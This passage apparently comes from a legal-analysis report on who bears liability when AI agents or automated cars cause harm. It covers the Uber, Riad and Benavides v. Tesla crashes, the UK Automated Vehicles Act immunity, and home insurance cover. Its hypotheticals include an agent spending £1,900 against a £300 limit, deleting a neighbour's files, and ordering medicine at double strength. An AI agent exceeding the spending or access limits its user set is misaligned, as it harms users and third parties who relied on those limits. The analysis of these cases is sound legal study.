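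Prosecutors did not charge Uber. In 2019 the county attorney who reviewed the evidence found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the US, named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause but also criticised Uber. The company had reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one, and it had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking for whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but did not correctly predict her path, and the software wasn't designed to alert the operator.

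Vasquez is an imperfect model for a private user because she was an employee. Watching the road was her whole job, so her duty was clearer than that of someone who approves an agent's requests between other tasks. Unlike a private user, she also had an employer that could pay compensation, and Uber settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks.

### Kevin Aziz Riad and the car's attention check

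Kevin Aziz Riad's case involved a car on general sale, his Tesla Model S. On 29 December 2019 it left a freeway in Gardena, California, with Autopilot on, ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic, killing the two people inside. He appeared to be the first person in the US to face a felony charge over a fatal crash involving a partially automated driving system (Krisher and Dazio, 2022).

Riad pleaded no contest to two counts of vehicular manslaughter with gross negligence. He faced more than seven years in prison, but in June 2023 the judge gave him probation. Autobody News' *Tesla Driver in Fatal Model S Crash in CA Gets Probation* reports a term of two years. The sentence also included 90 days of house arrest and 100 hours of community service, according to The Truth About Cars' *Tesla Driver Receives Felony For Fatal Autopilot Collision*. That December, Fortune (2023) reported that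 he would have to pay $23,000 in restitution.

A Tesla engineer testified that nobody had applied the brakes and that sensors had registered a hand on the steering wheel. Autopilot used pressure on the wheel to check whether the driver was paying attention, so Riad seems to have passed the car's test, but he was still prosecuted. Similarly, a court may find that a user who taps "approve" without reading was careless, even if the app requires nothing more.

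Experts saw the charges as a warning that drivers cannot rely on such systems to control the car, according to The Star's *As a criminal case against a Tesla driver wraps up* (2023). But both prosecutions are weak precedents because they ended in pleas. No jury decided how closely a person must watch an automated system, and no appeals court reviewed the question.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A civil case in Florida dealt more fully with the duties of both the driver and the maker. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot on. The system limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but he pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph. He dropped his phone and bent down to get it. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend,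 Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) records McGee's admissions. He knew that reacting to stop signs was his job, not the car's. He would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at 62 mph, if he had been looking. But he also testified that he expected Autopilot to stop for a parked car. The car had detected the stop sign, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it did not sound a warning or use its emergency brakes.

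He also had a history of ignoring warnings. In three months of ownership he had received 23 "strikeouts", each of which shut off Autopilot for the rest of a trip because he was driving inattentively. After a strikeout, he often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict his access to Autopilot.

Tesla argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash. In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom refused to dismiss the design claim on that ground. She reasoned that an injury can have several legal causes, so McGee's acceptance of responsibility did not make him the only person responsible. The plaintiffs had evidence that Autopilot's design made drivers complacent and that Tesla let them use it on roads it was not designed for. Drawing on an expert's report, she wrote that a user's discretion often cannot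 be "the sole means of user safety". At that stage she decided only that a jury could reasonably find against Tesla.

In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla, and assessed the victims' losses at about $129 million. Tesla's share was $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

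McGee's 67% share comes to roughly $86 million, but the verdict did not require him to pay it. *Tesla Argues It Deserves a New Florida Trial* explains that he had already settled a lawsuit over Benavides Leon's death and was not part of the trial. The jury's finding about him reduced what Tesla owed. A driver who had not settled could have faced a judgment far larger than most people could pay.

Tesla (2025) asked Judge Bloom on 29 August to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, again calling McGee the sole cause of the crash. Bloom refused in a decision made public on 20 February 2026, finding that the company had raised no new arguments. Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. On 9 July, the attorneys general of those three states filed a brief asking the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages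 to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That cut would leave Tesla owing about $170 million. The appeal was still pending in August, according to a case page by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby that supports Tesla.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and three other trade groups make the strongest case for leaving the blame with the driver. In *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), they argue that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that a reasonably safe product does not become defective because a reckless person misuses it. They warn that companies will leave out new safety features if adding one exposes them to claims for not adding more.

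Their point about available technology has some force, because Florida law judges a product by what was possible when the company made it. But the plaintiffs also relied on evidence that Cadillac already prevented drivers from using its Super Cruise system on unsuitable roads. A similar restriction might have prevented McGee from using Autopilot on the road he was driving, and the plaintiffs' expert thought he would then have paid more attention. If the Eleventh Circuit accepts that McGee was the sole cause, AI providers will cite the decision against users who approved a harmful step. If it upholds the verdict, users will have a good precedent for arguing that the provider shares the blame, but not that they are blameless.

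Other results have been worse for drivers. In the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the driver had been drinking, and the jury found that Tesla was not to blame (Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*). After a more recent crash in Texas, in which a Tesla hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman, the NTSB found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by fully pressing the accelerator (Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*), which makes it much harder to blame the software.

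### The moral crumple zone

All three cases rest on the principle that a person who keeps both the power and the duty to intervene is responsible for failing to do so. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish objects that the person sometimes has no real power to intervene. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the human operator to the part of a car that crushes in a collision to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little real control takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

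One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators thought the valve was shut, took steps that made the accident worse, and then received much of the blame.

Elish's objection explains part of what happened to Vasquez. Uber decided how many people would sit in the car and whether its emergency brakes would work, yet only Vasquez got a criminal record. People also struggle to keep watching a machine that rarely fails, and a company that relies on their attention knows this. But the control-room operators looked at their instruments and were misled by them, whereas Vasquez and McGee could have seen the danger by looking through the windscreen. It was fair to hold the two drivers responsible for not looking, even if the companies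 deserved blame too.

*Benavides* suggests that a civil court can answer much of the objection by making the company pay its share of the damages. A criminal court trying a distracted driver can't divide liability this way. It can give her a lighter sentence because the design was poor, but any conviction is for the whole offence, even if she was only 67% at fault.

### A user who approves every step

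Suppose the user who shares an online folder with her neighbour has agreed to approve each step her agent takes. One evening it sends her 60 requests. The 47th is a request to remove 412 duplicate files. They are the neighbour's business records, but she taps "approve" without opening the list.

Under the principle applied to drivers, she is at risk of liability because she could have kept the agent from touching the files by refusing. Her duty to the neighbour would come from ordinary negligence law, since any promise to review the agent's work is part of her contract with the provider. But the neighbour could use that promise as evidence that she knew somebody had to check the work.

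Whether she had real control depends on what the screen showed. If she could have tapped once to see a list of files with the neighbour's company name in their titles, she was like McGee, who only had to look up. If the screen showed only "Tidy folder?" and gave her no way to see the files, she was closer to the operators at Three Mile Island. Her approval then proves little about how careful she was, because she couldn't have learned from the screen whose files were involved. The neighbour would need a different argument, such as that she should never have given the agent access to his files.

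Between these extremes, a court could reasonably blame both her and the provider. The log might show that she had approved each of the previous 46 requests in under a second, which would count against her, as the strikeouts did against McGee. But it would also show that the provider kept sending the same kind of request despite having a record of her inattention, much as Tesla left Autopilot available to a driver who repeatedly misused it. If she had restarted the app to get around a pause meant to slow her down, she would probably bear most of the blame.

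She would need the provider's records to make this argument. Electrek reports that in *Benavides*, Tesla denied having certain crash data until an outside researcher retrieved it, and that the judge sanctioned the company in October 2025 for "willful" violations. A user with a $2,000 dispute is unlikely to hire a researcher, so she should save her own copy of the approval history.

### Where driving is a poor guide

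Drivers need a licence, so a court can assume that they know what a stop sign means and that they must watch for one, but nobody has to pass a test before approving an AI agent's requests. Detailed rules for road users, such as Britain's Highway Code, also help judges decide what a careful driver would have done. Users of AI agents have no comparable code covering, for example, how many files to open before approving the deletion of 412.

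A driver often has a better excuse than a user because the driver has less time to act. McGee had about 11 seconds, while a user can usually leave an agent's request until the next morning. A court may therefore expect more care from a user reading a request than from a driver reacting to the road. That would be less fair if a ticket sale was about to close, or if the agent sent more requests than the user could read.

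A driver using Level 2 assistance must also watch continuously. Consumer agents are meant to work while the user does something else, so it would make little sense to call her careless for not watching constantly. A duty to supervise is easier to defend when the agent stops to ask for her input, or when she learns that something has gone wrong.

The biggest difference between driving and delegating tasks to an AI agent is the danger to life. Legislators have created special offences for driving because a moment's inattention can kill. In Britain, a driver can go to prison for causing death by careless driving. No equivalent offence covers carelessly approving what software does, and the hacking offences require more than carelessness.

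Some agents could still endanger people, especially if users connect them to health services or smart-home devices. Suppose a woman in England cares for her father, and her agent orders his medicine at twice the right strength. She approves the order without reading it and gives him the tablets, and he dies. Prosecutors might consider gross negligence manslaughter, which requires a serious and obvious risk of death.

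*R v Rose* (2017) would help the carer. An optometrist had failed to examine the back of a boy's eyes, where she would have seen signs of the condition that later killed him. The Court of Appeal quashed her manslaughter conviction because the risk had to be obvious from what she knew at the time, not from what she would have learned from a proper examination. The carer could likewise argue that the risk was not obvious to her because she had not read the order. Her defence would be much weaker if the new strength was printed on the box, or if she knew the agent had already got a dose wrong.

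## Statutory immunity: the user-in-charge under the Automated Vehicles Act

Vasquez, Riad and McGee had to watch the road because the law still treated them as responsible for the driving. Under the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the person in the driving seat of a car that needs nobody to watch the road is immune from prosecution for the way it drives, and a company becomes responsible instead. A 2018 Act makes the insurer pay anyone the car injures.

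The immunity is not yet in force, and neither Act covers software that shops or sends email. But together the Acts show how a legislature can protect a private person who relies on a machine's decisions, and what it has to set up before doing so.

### Authorisation and the company responsible for the driving

The immunity applies only in a car that the government has authorised. To be authorised, a car must pass the self-driving test in section 1. Its maker must have intended it to travel autonomously, and it must be able to do so safely and legally. A car travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or the road in order to intervene immediately. Tesla's Autopilot, as McGee used it, would fail this test because the driver had to watch the road.

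Under the test, a car drives "safely" if it reaches an acceptable standard, and "legally" if the risk of a traffic infraction is acceptably low. In judging safety, the Secretary of State must consider a published statement of safety principles, which must be written with the aim of making cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The result depends on where and in what circumstances the car drives, so a car might pass on motorways but fail on city streets.

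Each authorisation classifies the self-driving feature. A "user-in-charge" feature needs a person in the car who can take over. A "no-user-in-charge" feature, which a driverless taxi might have, needs a licensed operator to oversee the journey instead.

Every authorised car must also have an "authorised self-driving entity", listed on a public register. The entity will usually be the manufacturer or developer, according to CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. It must have a good reputation, enough money and the competence to keep the car up to standard. If the car breaks a traffic rule, the government can fine the company or suspend the authorisation. According to the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024), it can also order the company to compensate road users for loss, damage, "inconvenience or annoyance". Withholding safety information from the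 regulator is a crime.

### What the immunity covers

Section 46, in Part 2 of the Act (*Criminal liability for vehicle use*), defines the user-in-charge as someone who is in a car with an authorised user-in-charge feature on, and who is in a position to control the car but is not controlling it. Under section 47, this person does not commit an offence arising from the way the car drives, including speeding, careless driving and causing death by dangerous driving.

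Section 48 removes the immunity in four situations:

- The car has issued a transition demand, which is a request that the user take over within a set time, and the time has run out.
- The offence concerns where the car has stopped or parked, and the user has chosen to leave it there.
- The car has entered a toll road or charging zone and nobody has paid.
- The feature is on somewhere it is not authorised to work, because the user deliberately interfered with the car's equipment or knew that someone else had.

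The last exception is narrow, because the user keeps the immunity if the feature switches on in the wrong place through a design fault. Tesla let McGee use Autopilot on a road it was not designed for. In an authorised British car, a similar failure would be the company's responsibility.

Under section 49, the user-in-charge still counts as the driver for every other purpose. She needs a licence and must stay under the alcohol limit. She also has to check that the car is insured and roadworthy, that its load is secure and that any children are wearing seatbelts. She does not have to watch the road. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) explains that she cannot use a mobile phone but can use the car's built-in screen, which switches off when the car issues a transition demand.

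The Act adds an offence for users who start a self-driving journey in a car that is obviously dangerous, for example because its tyres are bald. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or life if the car's dangerous state causes a death.

Section 51 puts part of the burden of proof on the user, who must prove that she was the user-in-charge at the time and that no transition demand had expired. She must prove this on the balance of probabilities, the standard English law applies whenever a defendant has to prove something. Even so, she will depend heavily on the car's records, since her own memory of whether the feature was on may not convince a court.

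### One journey, minute by minute

In this invented example, a woman owns a car with a self-driving feature authorised for motorways. The Act does not fix the length of the transition period, so the example uses ten seconds, the minimum in a United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping that many countries follow.

| Time | What happens | Her position in criminal law |
|---|---|---|
| 8:00:00 | She drives to the motorway | Responsible as an ordinary driver |
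| 8:05:00 | She switches the feature on | Immune for the way the car drives |
| 8:12:00 | The car does 62 mph through roadworks with a 50 mph limit | Immune, though the company may face a penalty |
| 8:20:00 | The car issues a transition demand | Still immune |
| 8:20:10 | The time runs out and she has not taken over | No longer immune, with one exception |
| 8:20:13 | The car and a van collide | Depends on why they collided |

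If a speed camera catches the car speeding at 8:12, she will need a record showing that the feature was on then. The company cannot use her presence behind the wheel as an excuse, because the car had to be able to obey the speed limit without her.

Between 8:20:00 and 8:20:10 the car must keep driving safely and legally. Suppose she takes over after four seconds, while the car is still speeding, and passes another camera a moment later. Section 47 still protects her if a careful and competent driver could not have slowed down in time, but not if she keeps driving at 62 mph for another minute.

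If she does nothing, the car must warn her again when the time runs out and deal safely with her failure to respond. Perhaps it slows to a halt in its lane, as its authorisation allows, and the van runs into it. She has lost her immunity, but that does not make her guilty. Section 49 prevents a court from treating the car's braking as something she did. The prosecutor would have to show that she was driving carelessly or dangerously by sitting at the wheel and ignoring a warning, which may not be hard.

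If the car instead swerves into the van, section 48(2) may restore the immunity. It applies when the offence results from the car's failure to deal safely with a user who has not taken over. She only needs enough evidence to raise the point, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. A collision three seconds after the deadline would itself be some evidence of that failure, because the car's maker had to plan for users who don't respond.

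Now suppose she fell asleep at 8:10. The Act does not mention sleep. The Department for Transport states in its notes that a user-in-charge must be awake, but the notes are not part of the law. A prosecutor could argue that a sleeping person is not "in position to exercise control" and so was never immune for the speeding at 8:12. She could reply that the phrase describes where she was sitting. The prosecutor's reading fits the purpose of the Act better, because a person who can't hear a transition demand can't serve as a backup.

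On the prosecutor's argument, she could also face a more serious charge. It is an offence to use a vehicle when nobody is in a position to control it, unless a licensed operator is overseeing a journey with a no-user-in-charge feature. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or life if the vehicle kills someone. Even if she won the argument about 8:12, she would lose her immunity at 8:20:10 because she slept through the transition demand.

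### The insurer pays the victim first

The 2024 immunity protects only against prosecution. The *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* governs compensation, and its rules on self-driving cars have been in force since 21 April 2021. If a listed automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer is liable for deaths, injuries and most property damage. The victim does not have to show that anyone was careless.

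Suppose the car hits a cyclist and he is entitled to £80,000 for his injuries. The insurer pays him and can then recover the money from anyone else liable to him, such as the manufacturer or another driver. He avoids a long lawsuit against a car company that may be based abroad. If he was partly to blame, the insurer can pay him less.

The user can also claim for her own injuries. Goudkamp notes in *Automated Vehicle Liability and AI* that this is unusual, because ordinary compulsory motor insurance covers everyone except the driver. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK’s Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the 2018 Act does not change the user's own liability in negligence, so the cyclist could still sue her, though he would have little reason to. The insurer would also gain little by pursuing her, since the same policy normally covers what she owes to others.

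Goudkamp expects disputes about the moments around a handover. If the user is hurt and the car was driving itself, the insurer owes her compensation. If she was driving, it owes her nothing, so it has a financial reason to argue that she had already taken over. The government is considering what data cars must store and when companies must share it with insurers. The Law Commissions, which reviewed this area of law for England, Wales and Scotland, recommended that cars record at least when the self-driving feature goes on or off, when the car issues a transition demand and when it detects a collision.

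### How a user can lose the insurance protection

Under section 3 of the 2018 Act, the user gets nothing for her own injuries if the accident was wholly due to her negligence in letting the car drive itself when that was inappropriate, for example if she switched the feature on in a flood despite the car's warning. If a faulty sensor also contributed, the accident was not "wholly" due to her negligence and she can still claim, though a court could reduce the amount. The cyclist is compensated in both cases.

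Section 4 deals with software, and the user can lose much more under it. An insurer can rely on it if the accident was a direct result of a software change that the policy prohibits and that she made or knew about, or of a missing update that she knew or should have known was safety-critical.

Suppose she ignored such an update for two months and that caused the crash. The cyclist's injury claim is worth £80,000 and hers £20,000. The insurer must pay him in full. If the policy allows, it can then recover the £80,000 from her and refuse her own claim, leaving her £100,000 worse off.

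A user-in-charge who has not installed an update might still be immune from prosecution, because section 48 makes no exception for missing updates. The user would lose that immunity if the car was obviously dangerous without the update. A user could therefore avoid conviction but still owe more money than most households have saved.

If the car is uninsured, she commits an offence by using it, and the immunity does not cover that offence because it has nothing to do with how the car drives. The cyclist also has no insurer to claim from. Goudkamp describes the owner as liable in that situation, but section 2(2) makes owners liable only for vehicles exempt from compulsory insurance, such as those of public bodies and the Crown.

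Victims of uninsured drivers can normally claim compensation from the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which insurers fund. At the end of 2025, the Department for Transport was still working with the bureau on how to cover self-driving cars. The cyclist might also sue the owner for failing to insure. In *Monk v Warbey* (1935), the English Court of Appeal held a car owner liable because he had lent his car to an uninsured driver. Applying that decision to an owner whose car drove itself would extend it, but a court might do so if the cyclist had no other way to get compensation.

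### What is in force in December 2026

Section 99 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets the Secretary of State bring most of the Act into force in stages. Since 1 January 2026, existing offences about tampering with vehicles and fitting unsuitable parts have covered software (Digital Policy Alert, *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*). Someone who installs software that makes a car dangerous on the road can therefore already be prosecuted.

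Most of the rules on permits for driverless passenger services followed on 15 May, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026). From 7 January 2027, companies may use words such as "self-driving" and "driverless" in marketing to British users only for vehicles that the government has listed or authorised. None of these steps brought the user-in-charge immunity into force. In June 2025 the government said it planned to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027.

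No car can be authorised until both Houses of Parliament approve the statement of safety principles. The consultation on a draft closed on 9 September 2026. ITS UK, a transport technology association, supported the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). In a wider call for evidence that closed in March, the government asked whether users-in-charge need training, whether they should be free to do things that drivers can't, and how long a transition period should last. Simmons & Simmons reported in late July that the government had not yet responded.

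Passenger services will probably come first. Companies have been testing cars in London, but nobody had launched a fully driverless passenger service in Europe by October, according to the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026). The committee was not convinced that safety results from American cities would carry over to London's streets. Passenger services will not test the immunity, because a passenger in a driverless taxi is not a user-in-charge.

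### Germany and Florida

Germany changed its Road Traffic Act in 2017 but still treats the person in the seat as the driver, even when she is allowed to look away from the road. She must take over without delay when the system prompts her to, or when obvious circumstances show that it can no longer work as intended. A German driver who sees smoke coming from the bonnet must therefore take over even without a prompt, whereas a British user-in-charge can wait for a transition demand.

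A German driver can still defend herself against a speeding fine, because the offence requires at least negligence, and the law allowed her to look away. In a civil claim, the car's keeper is strictly liable, and the driver is liable unless she proves that she was not at fault. The victim can claim directly from the insurer. If an automated function was driving, the maximum strict liability for deaths and injuries in one accident doubles to €10 million. The car must record when control passes between driver and system. It keeps the data for six months, or for three years if it was in an accident.

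The text of Florida's traffic code goes further than either country's law. Since 2019 it has treated the automated driving system as the operator while the system is on, whether or not a person is in the car. A person inside may text while the system is driving. Autopilot does not qualify, because it can't perform the whole driving task.

But Florida's rule does not name anyone to pay the fine, and software can't pay it. A 2024 California law addressed that problem by letting police send a notice of the violation to the manufacturer. Florida's rule also applies only to the traffic code, so it does not determine who compensates an injured pedestrian. Florida courts have long held car owners liable for the negligence of people they allow to drive, and a lawyer could argue that owners are also liable when they let software drive.

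Britain's scheme is the most useful of the three for someone who relies on automation. It makes a named company responsible, defines when responsibility returns to the user, and gives them time to respond. This answers much of Elish's objection to blaming people for machines they can't control.

### Testing the model on a shopping agent

Suppose the user whose agent spent £1,900 instead of £300 on an espresso machine lives in Britain. Applying exact copies of the two Acts to AI agents would not help her. Buying an expensive espresso machine is not an offence, so she does not need immunity from prosecution. The 2018 Act does not cover purely financial loss, so no insurer would refund the £1,900. The immunity would matter mainly for strict-liability offences, such as those she might face if the agent ordered a torch with a built-in stun device.

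A useful version of this immunity for users of AI agents would have to cover financial loss. It would also need the five things the British scheme for cars relies on: prior authorisation, a named company, compulsory insurance, a defined handover and recorded data.

A regulator could authorise a shopping agent for limited errands, much as it might authorise a car only for motorways. The authorisation could cover household goods from participating shops, up to a price the user sets. The regulator could fairly easily test whether the agent respects the limit, but it would be harder to test whether the agent shops well, because one buyer may want exactly the product that another considers a mistake. Providers also change their models often, and each change could alter how an agent behaves. The Department for Transport has the same difficulty with cars and has asked when a software update should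 require a new authorisation.

Naming a responsible company is simple for Dots or Muse but may be impossible for OpenClaw, which has no ordinary provider. Under the British model, the user of an unauthorised car has no immunity. OpenClaw's users would also have none, although they may need protection the most.

Compulsory insurance would be harder to arrange for shopping agents than for cars. British motorists have had to insure against injuring others since 1930, so insurers have decades of claims to work from, and police can use a number plate to check whether a car is insured. Nobody has comparable records for shopping agents. A faulty update could also make thousands of agents overspend on the same day. Self-driving cars share this problem, but car insurers can spread the risk across ordinary cars as well. Requiring the provider to insure would make more sense than requiring each user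 to buy a policy.

Handover is easier for a shopping agent than for a car. A car at 62 mph has to do something while it waits for its user, but an agent can usually refrain from buying. The rule could be that the agent buys nothing if the user doesn't respond, and that responsibility passes to her only when she approves a screen showing the item and the full price. The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act contains a similar confirmation step. The law would still need to limit how often the agent may ask for approval, to prevent alert fatigue.

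Recording data is technically the easiest part. The agent's log can show her £300 limit, the order and any approval. The law would have to give her access to the log and punish a provider that destroyed it, as the Automated Vehicles Act punishes anyone who deliberately destroys safety information that a regulator has required. A complete shopping history is sensitive, so the provider should keep it only for a fixed period, as German cars do with their recorded data.

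With all five in place, the espresso case would be quick to resolve. The log would record a £300 limit and no approval for £1,900, so the provider's insurer would refund her and collect the machine. If she had approved £1,900 on a clear screen, she would pay. This could work for purchases, where the user can state a limit in pounds, but much less well for an errand like Andrew Bird's, because no regulator could list in advance every way an agent might move someone up a waitlist.

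### Earlier proposals and the objections

In 1996 the lawyer Curtis Karnow proposed a "Turing Registry" to certify and insure software agents. Developers would submit their agents for testing and pay a premium based on the risk. The registry would compensate people harmed by a certified agent without a long argument about which programmer or user was to blame. Karnow expected companies to refuse to deal with uncertified agents, which would pressure developers to join.

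The European Parliament's 2017 resolution on robots, which also raised the idea of "electronic persons", came closer to protecting users. It asked the Commission to consider compulsory insurance like that for cars, with a fund for losses the insurance didn't cover. It also suggested limiting the liability of manufacturers, owners or users who paid into a fund. But the resolution defined smart robots as having at least a minor physical body, so it did not cover software-only agents.

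In 2020 the European Parliament proposed rules that covered software. Operators of high-risk AI systems would have been strictly liable for up to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and some financial losses, and would have had to carry insurance. Some users might have been worse off, because an "operator" could be the person who controls and benefits from the system, though a shopping agent would probably not have counted as high-risk. The Commission instead proposed the fault-based AI Liability Directive, which it later withdrew.

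Insurance Europe, which represents the region's insurers, has opposed general compulsory insurance for AI, arguing that insurers lack the claims data to set prices and that one scheme can't fit such different products. These are good reasons to start with a narrow use such as shopping, where losses are small and easy to count, but weaker reasons to do nothing, because insurers will not get the data until someone starts selling cover.

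Goudkamp criticises the 2018 Act because a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car gets compensation without proving fault, while one hit by an ordinary car must prove it, and only luck decides which car it is. The same criticism would apply if the law copied the scheme for agents. A man whose neighbour's agent deleted his files would receive money from an insurer without proving fault, but if the neighbour had deleted them herself, he would have to prove that she was careless. Supporters could answer that a victim can question a careless neighbour, whereas neither the victim nor the neighbour can examine the agent. That justifies making the provider or its insurer pay when the agent's design caused the loss, but not paying more readily when the neighbour gave the agent the wrong folder.

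## Insurance cover: when a policy will not pay

Under Britain's scheme for self-driving cars, an insurer pays the victim first. No such scheme covers software that shops, writes email or tidies files, so a user who is liable for harm her agent causes must rely on her existing insurance. For most people that is the liability part of a home or renter's policy, which pays for harm the policyholder does to others.

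### What home liability insurance promises

Many American insurers use standard forms from the Insurance Services Office (ISO). ISO's *Homeowners 3 Special Form* (2010) still applies in California, Florida, Texas and seven other jurisdictions, according to InsuranceXDate, a reference site for insurance agents. A 2022 edition with similar liability wording applies in most of the country.

Under the policy's main promise, the insuring clause, the insurer pays damages for which the policyholder is legally liable because of "bodily injury" or "property damage" caused by an "occurrence". ISO's form for renters has the same clause. Suppose an agent with access to a smart-home account runs the user's sprinklers all night and floods the neighbour's basement. If the user was careless and therefore liable, her insurer should pay, because water physically damaged the neighbour's property and nobody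 intended it. The 2011 edition also covers up to $1,000 of damage to other people's property without proof that the policyholder was at fault.

The insurer must also defend her in court at its own expense, "even if the suit is groundless, false or fraudulent". PropertyCasualty360's *Homeowners HO 00 03 03 22 Revisions* (2022) explains that the insurer owes this defence whenever the policy might cover the claim. In a dispute over $2,000, the lawyer could easily cost more than the damages, so the defence may be the most valuable part of the policy. British home policies more often promise to pay legal costs the insurer has agreed to in advance.

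The user must also tell the insurer about the incident as soon as is practical and help it investigate, which would probably include handing over the agent's log. She should not settle the matter herself, because under the ISO form she bears the cost of any payment she makes voluntarily. If she sends the neighbour $2,000 with an apology, the insurer may refuse to reimburse her.

### Older wording that can defeat a claim

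None of this wording mentions AI, but several parts of it can defeat a claim about an agent. The form defines an occurrence as an accident, and an insurer might argue that it was no accident when an agent selected and deleted 412 files. The better view is that the test applies to the user's own conduct. In *Liberty Surplus v. Ledesma & Meyer* (2018), a construction company faced a claim that it had negligently hired and supervised an employee who sexually abused a student. California's Supreme Court held that the company's negligence could be an accident even though the employee had acted deliberately. A user's careless supervision of software should qualify as an accident at least as easily.

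The user is in a weaker position if she approved the deletion herself. In *Fire Insurance Exchange v. Superior Court* (2010), homeowners had built partly on a neighbour's land, believing it was theirs. A California appeals court held that this was not an accident, because they had meant to build where they did. An insurer could make the same argument against a user who approved deleting 412 files, believing they were hers. Courts in some other states are more generous and ask whether the policyholder expected the harm.

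A separate exclusion removes cover for injury or damage that the policyholder "expected or intended", even if the result is worse than she had in mind. If she tells her agent to soak the neighbour's deck chairs and the water also ruins his basement, she has no cover for either. The exclusion does not apply if she was only careless.

A bigger obstacle to covering the neighbour's deleted business records is that they are data. The 2022 form defines property damage as physical injury to, destruction of, or loss of use of "tangible property", according to PropertyCasualty360. In *America Online v. St. Paul Mercury* (2003), a federal appeals court held that data and software are not tangible property, although a computer is. The policy therefore probably does not cover the $2,000 cost of rebuilding the records. If the neighbour also claims that his computer stopped working, the insurer may at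 least have to defend the user, as another federal appeals court required in *Eyeblaster v. Federal Insurance* (2010).

British policies can have the same gap. Policy Expert's *Home insurance policy wording* (2026) includes public liability cover and defines "accidental damage" as sudden, unexpected and physical damage that was not deliberate. Deleting a file is unlikely to qualify wherever the policy uses that term. By contrast, the German insurers' association's model terms for private liability policies cover the cost of restoring a third party's altered data, though individual insurers can depart from them.

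A claim for a purely financial loss fails for a similar reason. If an agent cancels a stranger's hotel booking and the stranger pays for a more expensive room, nobody is injured and nothing tangible is damaged. The ISO form also excludes most contractual liability, including the price of goods the policyholder has agreed to buy.

That contract exclusion does not apply to liability the policyholder took on for someone else in a written contract before the accident. This exception could matter to people who accepted an indemnity in a provider's terms. If Anthropic had to pay for the flooded basement and then claimed the money from the user, she could argue that this exception keeps her covered. The exception would not help with deleted files or defamation, because the insuring clause still requires injury or damage to tangible property.

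The business exclusion affects anyone who earns money on the side. Under the 2022 form, "business" includes a trade, profession or occupation, even an occasional one. Other paid activities don't count if nobody in the household earned more than $5,000 from them in the 12 months before the policy period. The limit is $2,000 in the 2011 edition. Someone who made $3,000 selling candles might therefore have cover in a state that uses the 2022 form but not in one that uses the 2011 form. A freelance designer could lack cover under both, because the income limit does not apply to an occupation. An unpaid volunteer who uses an agent to rearrange shifts is not engaged in business.

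### The AI exclusions in commercial policies

In July 2025 ISO published endorsements, which are optional pages that change a policy, containing exclusions for generative AI. Insurers have been able to add them to commercial policies since January 2026. PropertyCasualty360's *General Liability Endorsements* (2025) reproduces three of them.

CG 40 47 is the broadest of the three exclusions. It attaches to a commercial general liability policy, the basic policy that covers a business when it injures people or damages property. It removes cover for bodily injury and property damage "arising out of 'generative artificial intelligence'", and for "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. CG 40 48 attaches to the same kind of policy but removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 attaches to separate policies for products and completed work, and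 removes cover for bodily injury and property damage.

All three define generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model, trained on data, that can "create content or responses", including text and code. Agents such as Dots and Muse almost certainly meet this definition, because they work by producing text or code that other programs carry out. A policyholder might argue that the definition describes a chatbot and not an agent that opens doors. But the exclusion depends on where the injury came from, and does not require that source to be something a person read.

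Berkley, an American insurer, has gone further with an exclusion it calls "absolute". It applies to claims "based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" AI, even if a claimant only alleges that someone used, built or deployed it, according to Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*, a blog post by lawyers for policyholders. The exclusion's definition of AI closely resembles the one in California's AB 316 and includes systems that only make predictions or recommendations.

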